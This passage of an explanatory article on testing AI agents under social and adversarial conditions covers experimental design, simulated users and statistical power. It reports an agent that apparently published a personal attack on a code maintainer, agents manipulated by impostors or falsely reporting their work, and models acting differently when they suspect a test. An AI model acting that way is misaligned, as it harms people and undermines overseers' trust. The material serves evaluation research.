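Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person only pretended to be an agent. The main evidence for the first explanation is Shambaugh's reconstruction of the agent's GitHub activity. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It is very unlikely that a person did all of this by hand, but the operator could have sent an instruction in a few seconds.

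The operator's statement can't settle the question either, since they had reason to play down their role. One sentence in it literally says that they did tell the agent how to respond, though the surrounding denials suggest they left out the word "not". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* describes the attack only as alleged.

Even if the operator ordered the post, the case shows that an agent with ordinary tools could research a stranger and publish a personal attack on him. The operator had let the agent publish under its own name without anyone reading the text first. A rule requiring approval for posts about named people would probably have stopped this one.

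### When interruptions are part of the show

Some public agents should pay attention to their audience. Neuro-sama, an animated character controlled by a language model, plays games and sings on the streaming site Twitch. Viewers write in a live chat while it performs, and it answers aloud. Its creator, known as Vedal, sometimes appears beside it.

Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, analysed 1,891 comments from a YouTube channel where fans post clips of Neuro-sama's streams. They found that viewers enjoyed the AI's developing personality, autonomy and relationship with Vedal. In November 2025, Neuro-sama ranked eighth on Twitch's list of the most-subscribed streamers of all time.

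In the AI Village, viewers who got agents to play games distracted them from raising money. On a stream, however, an agent that drops its game to answer a strange question may be doing its job better than one that silently finishes the game. Tests need to define interruptions and unwanted messages in relation to the agent's purpose. Approval is also closer to an entertainer's real goal than to a shopkeeper's.

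Twitch temporarily banned Neuro-sama in early 2023 for "hateful conduct" after remarks that included doubts about the Holocaust. Viewers in the study also worried about emotional harm, the data used to train such systems and the difficulty of moderating a live performance. Delaying the broadcast would give a moderator time to act but would make the conversation less immediate.

The study describes what committed fans think and doesn't measure how often the agent behaves well. Fans chose the clips, so dull or unpleasant streams may be missing, and people who disliked the character had little reason to comment.

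### Why famous cases are poor evidence of frequency

People hear about public incidents because they are striking, and nobody has counted the agents that simply accepted a refusal. Suppose maintainers reject 10,000 contributions from agents, and five of the agents respond with a public attack. If the press covers four of the attacks and one rejection that the agent accepted, 80% of the stories will describe an attack, although only 0.05% of rejections led to one.

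Human involvement makes the selection worse. If people secretly write 1% of the posts on an agents' forum, and their posts are 100 times as likely to spread, people will write about half of the posts that go viral. So even if people wrote Moltbook's viral posts, we could infer little from that about who wrote the ordinary ones.

Different records would answer the questions that remain open.

| Open question | What would help answer it |
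|---|---|
| Which Moltbook posts did people write or order? | Owners' prompts, matched with server logs of how each post arrived |
| Do upvotes make agents post more? | Upvotes given to posts at random, then a comparison of agents' posting rates |
| Did the operator order the attack on Shambaugh? | Every message between the operator and the agent, with the model's inputs and outputs |
| Who wrote the combative lines in its personality file? | Dated copies of the file from before the attack |
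| Did viewers provoke the remarks that got Neuro-sama banned? | The live chat and the text the model received, both with timestamps |

Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a human platform in which one random upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

The records from the matplotlib case may be harder to obtain. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each company's logs would therefore be incomplete, and the operator could have altered any copy of the personality file kept on their own machine.

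## How to design tests with social and adversarial conditions

Several things changed at once between the two phases of Project Vend. Researchers can avoid this when they plan a test. They have to decide what to hold fixed, which condition to add, who plays the other people, what to score and how many times to repeat each run.

### What to hold fixed and what to add

Versions of a test should differ only in the added condition, so the task must stay the same. If Mara orders one meal in the first version and eight colleagues order in the second, the second task is harder even if nobody disagrees. In a fairer single-user version, Mara orders for the whole team and passes on everyone's wishes, including the disagreements. The correct order is then the same in both versions, and only the number of people writing to the agent differs. For a team of agents, the matching control is a coordinator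 that receives the same requests.

A test should specify both the kind of disturbance it adds and where the disturbance occurs. *AgentPerturb* (2026) treats these separately, with disturbances placed in the user's messages, written procedures, context carried over from earlier or tool specifications. Agents in its tests rarely questioned altered inputs and often passed on false information without checking it. A test of this weakness has to give the agent some way to check the information, because noise must leave the task solvable.

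A hostile person should be a separate condition from extra colleagues. If "Sam from facilities" appears whenever the extra colleagues do, a drop in success could come from the crowd or the attack. The test also needs a version in which Mara has said Sam may change the delivery address. Otherwise, an agent that refuses every stranger would get a perfect score.

Real attackers adapt, like the tester in the two-week live trial who rewrote his instructions each time Ash refused. A fixed script gives every model the same attack but can't adapt. Researchers could use both fixed scripts based on attacks found in live testing and an adaptive attacker limited to, say, ten attempts per run.

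### The lunch order in eight versions

If researchers want to study three conditions, each either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the lunch order. Testing all of them is called a factorial experiment.

- **Extra people:** the colleagues write to the agent themselves, instead of Mara passing on their wishes.
- **Interruption:** the agent learns halfway through that Priya has dropped out. In the other versions, it knows this from the start, so the right answer is always seven meals.
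- **Tool noise:** the first payment call times out after the restaurant has accepted the order. The agent can still look up the order to find out.

The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Tools work | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mara alone, no interruption | 92% | 82% |
| Mara alone, interruption | 84% | 74% |
| Extra people, no interruption | 86% | 76% |
| Extra people, interruption | 58% | 48% |

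The main effect of a condition is the average success rate of the four versions that include it, minus the average of the four that don't. For the interruption, it is

$$\frac{84 + 74 + 58 + 48}{4} - \frac{92 + 82 + 86 + 76}{4} = 66 - 84 = -18 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation gives −16 points for extra people (67 − 83) and −10 for tool noise (70 − 80).

An interaction measures how much the effect of one condition depends on another. When Mara is alone, the interruption lowers average success by 8 points, from 87% to 79%. With extra people, it lowers average success by 28 points, from 81% to 53%. The interaction is the difference between these effects, −28 − (−8) = −20 points. Tool noise lowers success by 10 points in every row, so it doesn't interact with either of the other conditions.

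Researchers who tested one condition at a time would miss how the conditions interact. They would see success drop from 92% by 6, 8 and 10 points in separate tests. They would then add these losses and predict 68% success with all three conditions present, but the actual rate is 48%.

Each yes-or-no condition added to a test doubles the number of versions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents take a tempting reward too early. It varied whether the agents saw each other's actions, the age and cravings of the person they played, and whether they had to question themselves first. This produced 64 combinations and, with eight models, 84,540 runs.

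Some combinations also make poor tests. When Froger and colleagues tried scenarios that artificially combined three or more abilities, the tasks became unnatural and the results were hard to interpret. A late cancellation and a payment failure could easily happen during the same group lunch order, so combining them is reasonable here.

### Who plays the other people

Scripts, language models or real people can play the colleagues. A script is easy to repeat but can't answer an unexpected question. A language model can, but it differs from people in ways that affect the results.

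Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it passed in all five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated rate. Its success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulation was about right for the first group but overestimated success for the second by more than 10 points.

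Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with people. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failures from each group. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the failures with people. Human customers were the main source of failure in 62.2% of their conversations reviewed, compared with 40% for simulated customers, for example because they misunderstood something or completed only part of the task. Developers who relied on simulation might therefore spend too little effort on helping customers recover from their own mistakes.

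In the study, the agent passed 30.8% of the hardest tasks with American participants and none in simulation. This finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers had selected tasks that the agent failed in all five simulated runs. An agent that normally passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the difference would appear even with a perfect simulator. New simulated runs of the same tasks would show how much.

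Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people in conversational behaviour, task outcomes and customers' ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings about real customers lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

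One recommendation is to compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) used the opposite order, first studying people using shopping assistants and then basing its simulation on that study.

These comparisons all involve one customer at a time, so they can't show whether eight simulated colleagues argue, joke or ignore messages as eight real ones would. Checking that would require groups made up entirely of people, because a single person among seven models would mostly be reacting to models.

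Models can also recognise tests, which threatens the validity of any simulation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models judge transcripts of tests and of real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Models don't always mention such suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked (45.5% compared with 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% compared with 11.0%). If one version of the lunch order looks more artificial than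 another, an agent may behave differently in the two partly because it recognises one as a test.

### What to count in the logs

A success rate usually depends only on how a run ends. To measure what happens during the run, the test harness can record when each message arrives, when the model receives it, which account sent it, and every tool call and database change.

| Measure | How to count it |
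|---|---|
| Unwanted messages | Messages to someone who has asked the agent to stop, repeats of questions that person has already answered, and messages that neither request nor provide anything the task needs |
| Time without action | The longest period in which a needed action was possible and the agent took none, excluding time spent waiting for a decision that only a person may make |
| Commitments with unread messages | Payments, bookings and other hard-to-reverse actions that the agent takes after a relevant message has reached the harness but before the model has received it |
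| Actions for unauthorised people | Requests from people without permission that lead the agent to change or disclose something, as a share of all such requests |
| Agreement between reported and actual state | The share of the agent's statements about its work that match the database when it makes them |

The invented run below ends with seven meals at the right address and within the cap, so a check of the final order would pass it.

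| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40:00 | The last of the eight lunch choices arrives |
| 11:41:00 | The agent asks all eight people to confirm their choices |
| 11:52:05 | Priya's cancellation reaches the harness |
| 11:52:20 | The agent pays for eight meals |
| 11:52:30 | The model receives Priya's message |
| 11:53:00 | The agent announces that it has ordered seven meals |
| 11:54:00 | The agent removes Priya's meal from the order |
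| 11:55:00 | The agent changes the delivery address at Sam's request |
| 11:57:00 | Mara objects, and the agent restores the address |

The log contains eight unwanted messages, 12 minutes 20 seconds without a needed action, one payment with an unread message, one action for an unauthorised person and one false report.

Researchers can measure spamming by counting unwanted messages, and freezing by timing how long the agent goes without acting. False reports can reveal that an agent is trying to appear successful. Checking whether an agent follows the wrong signal takes a separate test, in which the cue and the goal favour different actions. For example, five colleagues could cheer for a dish that contains peanuts, even though Mara has ruled peanuts out. Researchers would compare how often the agent orders that dish with and without the cheering.

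An agent can score well on some of these measures by doing nothing, so the results should also include the share of necessary messages it sent and the share of authorised requests it carried out. To test whether Sam's message caused the change of address, researchers can run the same scenario many times without it.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) uses similar measures to compare tool interfaces. For each combination of task, fault and model, it counts duplicate actions, unsafe commitments and incorrect final claims.

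### How often to repeat each run

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in success from 80% to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). A standard formula for the number of independent runs in each condition is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

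Here *p*₁ is 0.8, *p*₂ is 0.7 and *p̄* is their average, 0.75. The chosen significance level and power give 1.96 and 0.84. The result is about 293 runs per condition, or 586 in total.

In the lunch experiment, every run helps estimate all three main effects. Each estimate compares four versions with the other four, so about 74 runs of each version, or 592 in total, are enough to detect a 10-point main effect. Interactions are estimated less precisely because each is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the runs. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about four times as many runs, or 293 of each version. Detecting the 20-point interaction in the example would take about 74 runs of each version.

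Pairing can reduce these numbers. Researchers write many different lunch orders and run each one in both conditions, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of pairs as

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 - 2\rho\sqrt{p_1 q_1 p_2 q_2}\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

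where *q* is 1 − *p* and ρ is the correlation between the two results on the same task. With no correlation, the researchers need about 291 pairs, almost the same as before. With a correlation of 0.5, they need 147 pairs, or 294 runs instead of 586.

Kotawala compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, and pairing reduced the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15. Software can make this saving look larger than it is. Three of the five calculation methods he checked give a result for one group, and multiplying it by 1 − ρ produces about half the correct number of pairs (in one example, 515 instead of 1,028).

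Researchers would learn less from repeating the same lunch order 147 times than from using 147 different ones. If they run each task *m* times and the results for a task have a correlation of *c*, they need 1 + (*m* − 1)*c* times as many runs as they would if the runs were independent. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which used 13 repeats, this factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 13 repeats were equivalent to between about one and five independent runs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, can account for such repeats when it calculates the margin of error.

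The lunch experiment has three main effects, three interactions between two conditions and one among all three. If researchers test all seven at the 5% level and none is real, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look real. *Callability Is Not Operability* also made seven main comparisons and used Holm's method to limit this risk. The method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold. The researchers also fixed their analysis plan before looking at the combined results.

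### Agents in production have more supervision

Even a well-designed test can give misleading results about a product if it leaves out the people who supervise the agent. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents in production or pilot use. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. About 74% of respondents relied on people to check results, though only 31 answered that question. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in use.

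Builders also limited what their agents could do. One agent investigated faults in computer systems but could only read data and write reports for engineers. Others worked in an isolated copy of the system until their changes passed checks. Sixteen of the 20 teams had agents follow a planned workflow instead of choosing their own sequence of tasks.

In contrast, Gaia2 lets an agent take up to 200 steps, and agents in the two-week live trial could run any command on their machines. A failure at step 40 of a benchmark might never occur in a product where someone checks the work after ten steps. But neither Gaia2 nor the trial measures how well such a check works. Researchers could test this by planting errors in proposed lunch orders and counting how many the reviewer approves.

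Reviewers may miss many errors if they see only the finished result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during a task, because no pre-release test can cover every sequence of actions.

The survey dates from 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own contacts, so its percentages may not describe current practice or agents in general. The teams it surveyed had also managed to get an agent into use, perhaps because they had restricted it.

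### Simulation, live trial or staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives the agent few users and narrow permissions, then expands both if the agent works well. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes mattered less there and experts could step in.

| | Simulation | Live trial | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
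| Control | Researchers can change one condition at a time | Researchers choose the setup, but participants choose what to do | Developers can randomly assign users to versions, but other conditions keep changing |
| Realism | Depends on the simulated people and tools | Real people and tools, though participants may behave unusually | Real users and work, but with restrictions that can hide failures |
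| Cost | Mostly computing and writing scenarios | Participants' time, supervision and repairing damage | Continued monitoring and the cost of mistakes to users |
| Consent | Needed mainly for real people's data | Participants can agree, but outsiders often have no chance to | Users can agree, but employees may feel unable to refuse |

Simulation can take a lot of compute and time. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running every arrangement in their benchmark once takes about 5.4 billion tokens and, if the runs are done one after another, 370 hours. Tests with live participants also take a lot of time. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, four conversations took 35 to 40 minutes. At that rate, 293 conversations would take about 46 hours of participants' time, or about 370 hours if each were a group chat with eight people.

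Seshadri and colleagues described the procedure to participants beforehand, paid them and let them withdraw at any time. Rob Pike, whom the AI Village emailed, and Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had no such choice. An operator's consent doesn't cover the people an agent contacts or writes about.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by routing the agent's outgoing emails to a server that records but doesn't deliver them. They can still count the messages the agent tried to send. If a test requires replies, volunteers can play the strangers. A person should approve any message to a real outsider, and any public post about one, before it goes out.

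Consent is harder to get for tests in group chats because the agent reads everyone's messages, so every member has to agree. If each of eight colleagues has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all eight will agree only 43% of the time. The groups that do take part may be unusually tolerant of AI agents. Deleting an unwilling member's messages afterwards doesn't make up for the missing consent, since the agent has already read them and may have acted on them.

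### Can anyone repeat a messy test?

Results from such tests are hard to compare if every run is different, but this is much less of a problem in simulation. Gaia2 logs its scheduled events, so another team can give a different agent the same disruptions. Tying a fault to a particular action, such as the first payment call, also helps, because a random fault could hit one agent's payment and another agent's menu search.

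Repeated runs of a clean test also give different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested programming agents in 12 setups, running the same 500 tasks ten times in each. Within each setup, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

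A repetition therefore succeeds if it finds similar averages and effects, even if the conversations differ. Other researchers can also repeat a live trial in this sense if they use the same instructions, permissions and limits on attackers, and randomly assign new groups to the conditions.

Researchers can also turn an incident into a simulated scenario. For example, the false "Chris" who deceived Ash in a new private channel could approach a hundred copies of an agent in the old channel and a hundred in a new one, to measure how much the channel matters. Such scenarios cover only attacks that someone has already found, so researchers would still need live testing to discover new ones.
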